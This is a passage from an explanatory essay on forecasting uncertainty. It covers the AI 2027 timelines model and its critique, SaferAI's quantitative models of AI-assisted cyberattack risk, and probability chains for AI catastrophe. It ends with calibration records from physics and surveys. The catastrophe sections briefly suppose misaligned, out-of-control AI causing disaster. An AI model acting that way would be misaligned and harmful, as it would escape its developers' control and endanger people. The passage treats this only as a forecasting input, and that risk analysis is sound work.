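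The choice between typical and marginal horizons affects forecast dates less than the gap between them suggests. In the author's example, which weights the quadratic and power-law curves equally and sets a target of a 125-year horizon at 80% success, the mean date is June 2030 with typical horizons and April 2031 with marginal ones. A tenfold difference in horizon is only 3.3 doublings, which take little time when growth is fast.

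### The accelerating curve in AI 2027

In the AI 2027 forecast, one growth curve influenced the results so strongly that the measured horizon hardly mattered when that curve applied. *AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group used a separate timelines model to estimate when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

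The simpler of the model's two methods started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and extended it until it reached whatever horizon the forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need. The forecasters gave 45% weight to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, n doublings take

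T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months

With T = 4.5 and r = 0.9, this total stays below 45 months for every n, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years from any starting value.

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal pointed this out in a June 2025 critique. The table shows the effect on the curve without the model's other parts. The two required horizons are the forecasters' medians, 1.5 months and 10 years, converted to working hours.

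| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 20,000 hours | 234 months | 45 months |

With the superexponential curve, the forecasters' 80-fold disagreement about the required horizon changes the date by only eight months. Cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion adds another eight. The date depends mainly on the first doubling time and the rate at which doublings shorten. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, the 45-month limit would rise to 90 months, and at 15% it would fall to 30. But the original model fixed this rate at 10%. It also included no uncertainty in the starting horizon, though with this curve that omission has little effect on the date.

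The label "exponential" was also misleading. The model assumed that AI would speed up AI research and applied this speed-up to every curve, so even in the exponential case, the horizon grew faster than exponentially in calendar time. titotal ran the model backwards from 2025 and found that it implied research had accelerated much more since 2022 than one of the forecasters had estimated.

To test how much could be inferred about acceleration from the data, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to the 11 horizons METR had published. Both curves accelerated and fitted almost equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves from different assumptions about which past data to trust, and their forecasts for when a superhuman coder would arrive ranged from within a year to never.

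The second method started from progress on the RE-Bench benchmark. Its logistic curve needed an upper limit, which the forecasters set at a score of 2.0, above the 1.5 they expected from the best human. They reported that changing the limit to 1.75 or 2.25 made little difference. But titotal noted that with a limit of 1.4 the curve would never reach 1.5, and that fitting the limit to the data put it close to existing scores. The forecasters replied that such a fit deserves no weight, because reference solutions already score higher than that limit. This is a good use of outside knowledge, but it means the benchmark trend did not determine the limit. The simulations also did not use the fitted curve directly, since each forecaster entered a range of dates for reaching 1.5 based on their own judgement.

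### The reply and the revisions

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several corrections. With Lifland's parameters, the fixes and improvements together moved the time-horizon method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing one bug in the formula for AI's effect on research accounted for nine months of that delay and also made the backward runs look much better.

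The group now thinks 45% was too little weight for the superexponential curve, and it relies on two conceptual arguments more than on the recent speed-up. One is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR defines task length by human time. If such a system arrives at a finite date, growth must become faster than exponential before then. The other is that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would take less new ability than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

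In the comments on the project's December 2025 model, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, pointed to a toy version of the first argument. Suppose a person's performance after time t is h₀ + ht and an AI system's is a₀ + at. The system starts ahead (a₀ > h₀) but improves more slowly with time (a < h). The person catches up at

t = (a₀ − h₀)/(h − a)

which is the system's horizon. As a approaches h, the horizon goes to infinity, even if a itself rises at a steady rate.

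A physicist replying to AI Futures Project objected that the performance of people and machines doesn't rise linearly with time and eventually reaches a ceiling. He compared AI with chess programs, which kept improving at a steady rate after they overtook people. Another commenter noted that computers have long helped engineers design better chips, yet transistor density grew roughly exponentially.

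The infinite-horizon argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. The project concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until just before the horizon becomes infinite. Lifland estimated how much easier doublings become as tasks get longer, without looking at what his estimates implied for the model. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks implied an r of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years implied about 0.7. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months with a constant r of 0.93 and after 15 months with 0.7. He chose 0.92 for the next model, partly because 0.7 fitted the past poorly.

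AI Futures Project also answered the point about nanoseconds. It ties the pace of doubling to how capable systems are, so an analyst who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. With that adjustment, halving the starting horizon from 15 to 7.5 minutes adds a full doubling of five months to the forecast. If the first doubling time stays at 4.5 months, the same change adds less than one month to the time needed to reach 20,000 hours. The effect of measurement error therefore depends heavily on an assumption that the horizon data do little to test.

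The two sides also disagreed about whether such a model is worth publishing. In titotal's view, people should not base life decisions on a model without strong theoretical support or validation against data, and should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The project replied that the alternative to a flawed model is unaided intuition. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to assume something about how soon AI will transform legal work, even if they never state a probability. People also can't choose a plan just by assuming "extreme uncertainty", since spreading the probability evenly over 1,000 years would lead to very different choices from giving some weight to AI companies' short forecasts.

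Publishing the model did help people find its errors. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi praised the exchange because the forecasters published a model, a critic examined it closely, and they made it less wrong. But this supports publishing a model more than it supports relying on its first result. Readers who adopted the median of August 2027 would have had to move it by more than two years because of corrections to the analysis alone.

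### Separating model output from judgement

The group's later forecasts concern an "automated coder", an AI system that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

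A plain exponential gives a rough idea of how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. If that horizon doubles every 5.5 months, it reaches three working years of 2,000 hours each in about 68 months. Shortening the doubling time to four months brings that forward by about 18 months, and lowering the requirement to one working year brings it forward by another six. The change in doubling time came mainly from new data, and the change in the requirement from a judgement about what the data mean.

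The AI Futures Project's next update, in mid-2026, added two other ways of setting the capability level needed for an automated coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates the factor S by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest version, S − 1 doubles every D months until S reaches the level of an automated coder:

months remaining = D × log₂[(S at automated coder − 1)/(S now − 1)]

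Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20, which together give about 21 months. Measurement matters much more here than in the superexponential example. He treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study's results, as roughly a lower bound on the present speed-up, and using it gives 44 months. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4, which gives 13 months. Shortening the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5 has a smaller effect, reducing the 21 months to 15. Asking more people the same questions would not resolve the uncertainty about the present speed-up, because the main concern is bias. METR suspected that developers who expected AI to help were less likely to join its study, and the forecasters think that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the speed-up.

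All three methods gave similar dates, which the group took as somewhat encouraging. But the methods' errors are unlikely to be independent, since the same people chose the parameters for all three and the methods share a model of how fast AI capabilities grow. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but may have favoured their existing views without realising it. Lifland had also seen the simple speed-up model's results before he set his parameters for it.

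The update gives each forecaster's model output separately from an "all-things-considered" forecast that allows for what the model leaves out. Lifland moves his forecast later because the model may be wrong and training data may run short. He made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model's median, from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks 2030 was closer to right. Brendan, a third forecaster, found the model too confident. He lowered its probability that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Kokotajlo stayed close to the model and became slightly more confident because the three methods agreed.

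These adjustments are judgements, and the amounts are hard to check. But publishing them separately lets readers see that Brendan's ten points came from his doubts about the model rather than a measurement. The group also said its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude delays from regulation.

### Where the weights come from

When several curves fit equally well, a combined forecast depends mainly on how much weight each one gets. For example, if we treat the 95% intervals of the straight-line and quadratic curves from the LessWrong reanalysis as normal distributions, the probability of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 is below 1% with the straight line and about 75% with the quadratic. The combined probability is 15% if the quadratic gets 20% of the weight, 38% if it gets half, and 60% if it gets 80%. Any weight on the saturating curve would lower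 these figures.

Bayesian model averaging still requires the forecaster to choose how much weight to give each curve, because data that don't favour any curve leave the prior weights almost unchanged. Those weights have to come from theory, such as the argument about infinite horizons, from the history of other technologies, or from judgement. All of these are legitimate, but readers can't tell from a single blended probability which was used.

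Forecasters should publish the forecast from each curve, the weight they gave it and why, and any later adjustment. A reader who thinks 45% is too much for a superexponential curve can then substitute another number and recalculate the forecast. Forecasters should also vary the curve itself when testing a model, because a narrow test can miss the assumption that matters, as in the RE-Bench example. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that independent organisations stress-test influential AI forecasts and publish sensitivity analyses.

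## Risk models that turn capability scores into estimates of harm

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would cover only what AI systems can do. The harm they cause also depends on who uses them, how often, and against which targets. A risk model combines these factors with a capability score to estimate harm.

In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation, published one of the first systematic attempts to turn AI capability scores into numerical estimates of harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

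### From a benchmark score to an expected loss

The method starts with scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking. The nine cyber scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each scenario,

expected annual loss = N × A × P × D

where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage per success in dollars.

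SaferAI breaks P into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. An attack succeeds only if every listed step does. SaferAI first uses incident data, case studies and expert review to estimate all the factors for a world without useful AI. These estimates are the baseline for measuring uplift, the increase in risk from AI assistance.

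Two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, link the risk estimates to AI capability. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. For each factor, an expert estimates what its value would be if attackers had full access to an AI system that can reliably solve a certain benchmark task but nothing harder. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty maps capability to risk.

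SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one risk model, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. It has ten factors, so each expert had to give 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed their first answers before giving final ones. For the other eight risk models, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

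### How the simulation works

SaferAI combines the experts' ranges into a range for the total loss by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. The results form a distribution for the expected annual loss. More repetitions make this distribution smoother but can't correct errors in the experts' answers.

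Probabilities get a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. Quantities such as the number of attackers get a PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. If m is the most likely value, then

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

The width of a range can therefore change the average as well as the spread. In an invented example, an estimator thinks the baseline number of attackers is most likely 100 but could be anywhere from 50 to 1,000, which gives a mean of about 242. The estimator expects AI to attract more attackers and raises the most likely value to 120, but gives a narrower range of 60 to 240. The mean drops to 130.

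### What the nine cyber models showed

SaferAI compared the baseline with AI capabilities as of October 2025, when the best results it used were 55% of tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The expected loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was generally higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowered the means as in the invented example. At least part of the apparent benefit to defenders therefore came from how the language model expressed uncertainty.

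The distributions widened in almost every scenario as the assumed capability rose. Some widening is expected, because a loss ten times as large with the same percentage uncertainty has ten times the spread in dollars. Murray and colleagues removed this effect in the ransomware model for smaller businesses by dividing each distribution by its interquartile range, the width of its middle half. After this adjustment, the human experts' distributions still had heavier tails at higher capabilities, while the simulated experts' distributions showed no clear pattern.

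To find out which factor mattered most to the spread, SaferAI used Borgonovo's delta, which is usually written as

δ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | x)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the distribution of the total loss, and f(y | x) is the distribution once factor x is known. A delta of zero means that learning the factor would not change the distribution of the loss. All four factors contributed to a similar extent, so better data on any one of them, such as the number of attackers, would still leave the loss uncertain. But the index compares only factors already in the model, so it can't show how the spread would change if the model had different steps.

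The simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, especially at high capability levels. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Their distribution was so skewed that its mean lay above its 75th percentile.

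The simulated experts' narrower ranges are weak evidence of better knowledge. All five were the same language model with different instructions, so they probably shared many errors. The human ranges may not be reliable either. If experts allowed for their disagreements with each other, those furthest from the group average would give the widest ranges. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the average and the width of its range averaged only 0.38, and for individual experts it ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. No outcome data exist to check which group was closer to the truth, but the ranges for the eight risk models without human estimates of uplift are probably too narrow.

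### What the simulation varies and what it holds fixed

The simulation varies the value of each factor and the expert who supplies it. It holds the AI system's benchmark result fixed, so measurement noise doesn't contribute to the spread of its estimates. It could include that noise by using a distribution for the result instead. For a system that solves 22 of Cybench's 40 tasks, the standard error of the success rate is about 8 percentage points if the tasks are independent.

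The equation, the list of steps and the choice of scenarios are also fixed, so the reported spread is mostly parameter uncertainty. Some model-form uncertainty enters through the experts, who differ on how skill on a benchmark would help an attacker, but they can't change the multiplication or add another route to success.

The table gives the direction in which some of the fixed assumptions would probably push the estimates.

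| Fixed assumption | Likely effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Defenders don't adapt to attackers' use of AI | Too high |
| Safeguards never stop attackers from using the AI system | Too high |
| Attacks can succeed only through the listed steps | Too low |
| At a given capability level, a higher success rate doesn't attract more attackers | Too low |
| Benchmark results reveal everything the system can do | Too low if testers failed to bring out its full ability |

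Murray and colleagues expect the last of these to matter most if modellers ever include it, because one failure to bring out a system's abilities would make the estimates from every risk model that uses the result too low. The errors in the table may not cancel out, and the simulation does not show their combined size.

The output is a distribution for the average annual loss, not for the loss in a particular year, so it is also easy to misread. Suppose an attack succeeds once a decade on average and costs $1 billion each time. The expected annual loss is $100 million, but even if every factor is known exactly, the actual loss is zero in most years and $1 billion or more in others. SaferAI left out this year-to-year variation to keep the first version simple. It recommends separate models for rare, extreme losses because experts find it hard to account for them when estimating an average.

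### Whether the steps move together

Whether a risk model treats the steps of an attack as independent can change its estimate even when every input stays the same. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each has a success probability of either 0.3 or 0.9, with both values equally likely. The average for each step is 0.6. If the three probabilities vary independently, the attack succeeds with an average probability of 0.6³, or 0.22. If they are always equal, perhaps because the same security team protects every part of the network, the average is (0.3³ + 0.9³)/2, or 0.38. The standard deviation of the attack's success probability rises from 0.21 to 0.35. With ten such steps, the averages would be 0.006 and 0.17, a nearly 30-fold difference.

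SaferAI's simulation falls between these two cases. In each repetition, it takes all the factors from the same expert, which preserves differences between optimists and pessimists. If one expert gave 0.3 for each of three steps and another gave 0.9, the simulation would correctly return 0.38. But it draws each of an expert's steps independently, so if a single expert were unsure whether all three probabilities are 0.3 or 0.9, it would return 0.22 instead of 0.38.

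The wording of the questions can correct part of this error. SaferAI asks experts to estimate each step's probability assuming the previous step succeeded. In the example, success at the first step is evidence of weak defences, so a careful expert would give 0.6 for the first step, 0.75 for the second and 0.84 for the third. These multiply to 0.38, the correct average. The simulated standard deviation would still be 0.26 instead of 0.35, because the draws remain independent.

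Experts might not reason this carefully, and they could misunderstand the question. Murray and colleagues treat conditioning on the previous step as equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier ones, which is correct if an attacker can complete a step only after completing every step before it. An expert who considered only the second step when estimating the third would give 0.75 again, and the total would be 0.34.

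The benchmark result also links the steps, since a more capable system improves all of them. This helps when comparing capability levels, but it can't show how the remaining uncertainties in the steps are related at a single level. The method also doesn't measure how the number of attackers varies with their chance of success. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling more of these dependencies in future.

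### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

Jackson and co-authors proposed a different approach in a paper that uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a risk threshold. Crossing the threshold could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. Jackson and colleagues later compared this approach with SaferAI's in a 2026 workshop report. People who worked on each method co-wrote the report, so the comparison isn't independent.

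A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. SaferAI also writes its models as Bayesian networks, but in a reduced form that gives the overall probability of success and can't be used to answer most other questions. Jackson's approach models individual attack sequences in less detail than SaferAI's does, and models the causes that connect them, including defences, in more detail.

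In the three-step example, the network could include a variable for whether defences are weak, with an arrow to each step. It would then give the correct 0.38. If the first step succeeded, the probability of weak defences would rise from 50% to 75%, and the chance of completing the other two steps would rise from 0.45 to 0.63. The network could also show that a safety measure that reduced the initial probability of weak defences to 20% would lower the attack's overall chance of success to 0.17.

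The model's structure matters especially when a regulator sets a threshold. If the limit were a success probability of 0.3, the system in the example would pass under a model that treats the steps as independent and fail under one that treats them as linked. More testing of the individual steps wouldn't show which result to use.

Bayesian networks have their own limits. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these because there is little data. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a basic network can't represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. The modeller still has to choose the arrows, so if nobody thinks of a common cause, the network will leave it out just as the simpler model does.

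### More detail or more models

At the workshop, 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed how detailed a risk model should be. Some doubted that the available data justified more complexity. Jackson and colleagues warn that fine detail can give a false sense of accuracy when results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. The number of possible dependencies also grows quickly, from ten pairs with five parameters to 45 with ten, and modelling each one can introduce more uncertain numbers.

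Detail can make a forecast look too precise. Suppose a model multiplies estimates for ten steps, each with an error of about 10%. If the modeller treats the errors as independent, they partly cancel, and a typical error in the product is a factor of about 1.35. But if a common misunderstanding makes every estimate 10% too high, the product is about 2.6 times the true value.

Murray and colleagues point out that more detail can help, because experts find a narrow step easier to estimate than a whole attack, and a benchmark is more likely to match a narrow step. But experts may imagine different methods for each step, and their combined estimates may then describe an attack that couldn't happen. An expert estimating a whole stage can also allow for methods that nobody listed. SaferAI therefore splits a stage only when it expects the split to remove more error than it introduces.

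The workshop favoured using several models partly because different decisions need different ones. A regulator enforcing a threshold may want cautious, high estimates. A company choosing between two defences may only need to know which reduces risk more, and two models could rank the defences the same way even if their estimates of annual losses are very different.

Risk models are harder to validate without a record of outcomes, and Jackson and colleagues note that waiting for catastrophes to provide one would defeat the models' purpose. They suggest testing whether results stay stable when inputs change, and checking individual parts of a model against evidence. These tests can reveal instability, but a model that gives stable results may still be wrong.

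SaferAI tested its review process by secretly falsifying three of 12 baseline probabilities before sending them to an expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that a reviewer can catch bad numbers, but it comes from one person and doesn't test how the model combines the numbers.

Predictions about real attacks would be a better test of these models. One of SaferAI's models implies that ransomware groups will make substantially more double-extortion attacks, in which they both encrypt and steal data, once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. The absence of an increase would count against the model, but the cause of any increase will be hard to identify because AI systems and criminal practices are both changing quickly. SaferAI also hopes to publish predictions before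 controlled studies of how much AI helps attackers, since such studies would separate AI's effect from other trends.

### An average risk of 1.6% or 9.65%

Forecasters have even less evidence for testing models of AI catastrophe. Many of them multiply a chain of conditional probabilities, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did in a 2021 report. His six probabilities include the chance that people build advanced AI and the chance that aligned AI, which reliably does what its developers intend, is much harder to build than misaligned AI.

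In 2022 a modeller with experience in health economics kept this structure and varied the numbers. He surveyed people interested in AI risk, drew one answer at random for each step, and multiplied the answers to get a synthetic forecast. He repeated this many times to get a distribution of risk. About 33% of the forecasts were below 1%, and about 8% were above 35%. He summarised the distribution with the geometric mean of the odds, which converts to a probability of about 1.6%. The arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

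Drawing each step's answer separately mixes one respondent's optimistic answers with another's pessimistic ones. If some respondents are pessimistic about every step, keeping each person's answers together, as SaferAI does, would raise the arithmetic mean for the same reason that the result in the three-step example rises from 0.22 to 0.38.

The choice of mean mattered because he had entered the essay in a contest for arguments that might change a charitable fund's estimates of AI risk. A commenter pointed out that 9.65% was close to the fund's existing estimate, and objected that a decision requires the arithmetic mean. If an event's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, its overall probability is 25%. Someone who wins $80 if it happens and loses $20 if it doesn't will gain $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, which would make the same bet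 look like an average loss of $11.

The modeller replied that the geometric mean is a reasonable default for pooling different people's forecasts, and that his inputs were still somewhat like forecasts. He preferred the geometric mean only slightly, and thought that no average could replace the distribution. He argued that it should affect how a funder spends its money if most of the probability lies in worlds where the risk is either tiny or very high.

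The commenter agreed that distributions can be useful, but only if they separate what a funder can change from what it can't. For example, a 10% risk could mean an even chance of a 1% or 19% risk, or a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. In the second case the outcome looks nearly settled, but the funder may still prevent most of the harm if its work can influence whether the risk is 99.1% or 0.1%.

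The commenter is right to use the arithmetic mean for a bet or a spending decision that depends on how likely catastrophe is. The geometric mean can be a sensible way to pool several people's estimates of one probability, but when a single forecaster believes the risk might be 1% or 49%, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean. The sixfold gap between 1.6% and 9.65% came only from the choice of summary statistic, since the survey answers and model structure were the same.

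### Letting alignment come first

In a second essay in 2023, the modeller changed the model's structure. Carlsmith's model has no dates, so it can't represent a case in which researchers solve alignment before a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In the new version, an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, and unrelated disasters such as a pandemic are competing events, and whichever comes first prevents the others. He fixed the probabilities of the steps at their survey averages and drew the dates at random from the survey, so that any difference in the results would come from the structure.

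The estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. The survey's median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on the wording, and its median date for alignment was 2060. About a fifth of respondents expected alignment first. The race allows for that possibility, whereas a model that used only the medians would always put alignment after catastrophe.

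A rough calculation gives a similar result. If catastrophe would come around 2055 and alignment around 2060, each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of ten years, alignment comes first about 36% of the time. The ten-year figure is invented, but the calculation shows that alignment can still arrive in time in many cases when it comes five years too late on average.

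Part of the reduction is not good news, because some of the probability moved to other disasters that happened before AI could cause one. The result also depends on treating alignment as a single event that removes the risk completely. The modeller acknowledged that progress might come in several partial steps, and that Carlsmith's simpler model doesn't require specifying them. He considered the race model better suited to a question about dates, but didn't claim that it was better in general.

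Other structural changes could raise the estimate. In 2022 Nate Soares criticised Carlsmith's model for assuming that several things must go wrong before catastrophe occurs, when perhaps several things must go right to prevent it. With six independent conditions, each with a probability of 60%, the probability of catastrophe is about 5% if catastrophe requires all six and about 95% if safety requires all six.

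Comparisons like these show how sensitive an estimate is to a particular assumption. They can't show which structure is right, because the survey contains only opinions about the inputs and no outcomes to test either model against. The one-third reduction is the effect of one change, not a measure of all model-form uncertainty. A modeller who started from Soares's objection would have reported an effect in the other direction.

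## The record of precise measurements and of forecasts

Physicists, demographers, pollsters and weather forecasters have records of past results, which modellers of AI catastrophe lack. We can use these records to check how often the error bars contained the true value and what went wrong when they didn't.

### Physical constants

When physicists measure a constant such as the speed of light, they report a value and an uncertainty. That uncertainty unavoidably includes a subjective judgement about possible systematic errors, as Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) point out in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*. They assessed that judgement by examining how measured and recommended values had changed over time, and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors.

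*The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) uses a surprise index, the share of new results that lie more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. The index would be 2% if the old values and error bars were right and the errors were normally distributed. For physical measurements, it was between about 10% and 40%.

*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* cites Avogadro's number and the mass of the electron among its examples from this history. According to Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, the recommended mass of the electron in 1961 was 0.510976 MeV/c², with a standard error of 0.000007. The 1990 value was 0.51099906, 3.3 of those standard errors higher. The 1961 value was still right to within 0.005%, so for most purposes only its error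 bar was wrong.

Some of these errors came from an input that every repetition shared. A 2002 reprint of *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* describes Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Timing more oil drops would not have corrected that error. Agreement between experiments can also mislead. Six measurements of the degree of CP violation, a quantity in particle physics, agreed reasonably well before 1973, but later and more accurate ones differ from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explains the gap.

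One likely reason for such false agreement is that experimenters look harder for mistakes when a result is unexpected. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes how Einstein and de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property, in 1915. They expected a value of 1 and got 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2, nearly ten standard deviations away. The American physicist Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of their result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

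Measurements of the speed of light also clustered around one value for years, then jumped to another, often many error bars away. Between 1935 and 1941 they converged on a value 17 km/s below the one accepted today. Two writers had tried to explain discrepant results by changing the model, proposing that the speed of light was falling or oscillating, but the discrepancies turned out to be measurement bias.

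Henrion and Fischhoff found one quantity whose error bars were not too small, the ratio between two standards for the ohm. Experimenters knew that this ratio should be one. Jeng reports that, given the stated error bars, their results had only a 1 in 200 chance of falling so close to one. This exception therefore probably reflects what experimenters expected more than good calibration.

### Shlyakhter's inflation factor

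Shlyakhter used records of this kind to estimate how much wider error bars should be. For each old result he calculated

x = (true value − reported value) / reported standard deviation

taking a much more precise later measurement as the true value. He then assumed that the real standard deviation is t times the reported one, and that t varies from case to case with density

f(t) ∝ exp(−(t − 1)²/(2u²)) for t ≥ 1

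The number u measures how badly people in a field tend to understate their errors. If u is 0, every error bar is right and x follows a normal distribution. As u rises, its tails get much heavier, because a few badly understated error bars produce most of the extreme misses.

| u | Where it fits | Chance of an error above 2 reported standard deviations | 95% interval, in reported standard deviations either side |
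|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct error bars | 5% | 1.96 |
| 1 | Physical and environmental measurements | about 25% | 3.8 |
| 3 | Population and energy projections | almost 50% | about 8.1 |

The last figure comes from Shlyakhter's approximation for the tail, exp(−x/(0.7u + 0.6)). Based on this record, a reported 95% interval should be about twice as wide for a measurement and about four times as wide for a projection.

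The measurements included 79 pairs of old and new values for elementary particles, 185 for the magnetic moments of nuclei and 76 for neutron scattering. The population data were United Nations projections made in 1973 for 1985, and the energy data were US government projections for 1990. The projections gave low, reference and high estimates but no probabilities, so Shlyakhter assumed that each low-to-high range was meant to have a 68% chance of containing the outcome. Assuming a higher chance would have made the forecasters look even more overconfident.

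The factor of four is probably too small for the population projections, because he excluded errors of ten standard deviations or more, leaving 114 of 164 countries. If the other 50 were all excluded for this reason, an interval of 8.1 standard deviations would have contained the outcome for only about two-thirds of the 164. Excluding gross mistakes is reasonable when estimating the shape of ordinary errors, but a forecaster can't exclude them in advance.

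After many apparent discoveries were not confirmed, particle physicists adopted a different safeguard, requiring a deviation of five standard deviations before claiming a discovery. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large less than once in a million tries if errors were normal, but about 2% of the time if u = 1.

### The big data paradox

Physicists can often put a misleading error bar down to an unsuspected fault in the apparatus. In a survey, the fault may lie in who answers. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for the resulting error. For a sample of n people from a population of N,

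sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. The formula holds regardless of how the survey chose people.

In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average and typically about 1/√N in size. The error is then about σ/√n, the usual standard error. But if people with one answer are slightly more likely to respond, ρ can be much larger. Dividing the error by σ/√n gives

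error in standard errors = ρ × √(N − n)

The United States has about 255 million adults, and the square root of that number is about 16,000. A correlation of only 0.005 therefore puts the estimate 80 standard errors from the truth.

Because N matters so much, a sample that seems very large may contain little information. Meng called this the big data paradox: the more data we have, the surer we are to fool ourselves, as with the biased observations in the earlier invented example.

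### The 2021 vaccination surveys

In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) published counts of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The counts allowed them to measure ρ, which is rarely possible. The margins in the table are rough calculations from the sample sizes and adjustments for weighting that they report.

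| Survey | Responses | Approximate 95% margin | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | Error divided by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | ±0.2 points | 17 points | 70 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | ±0.8 points | 14 points | 18 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | ±3.3 points | 4.2 points | 1.3 |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Census Bureau's intervals missed it in almost every wave. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. A rough check for May gives a similar answer, because the standard error of a random sample of n people is about 0.5/√n here, which equals 17 points when n is about 9.

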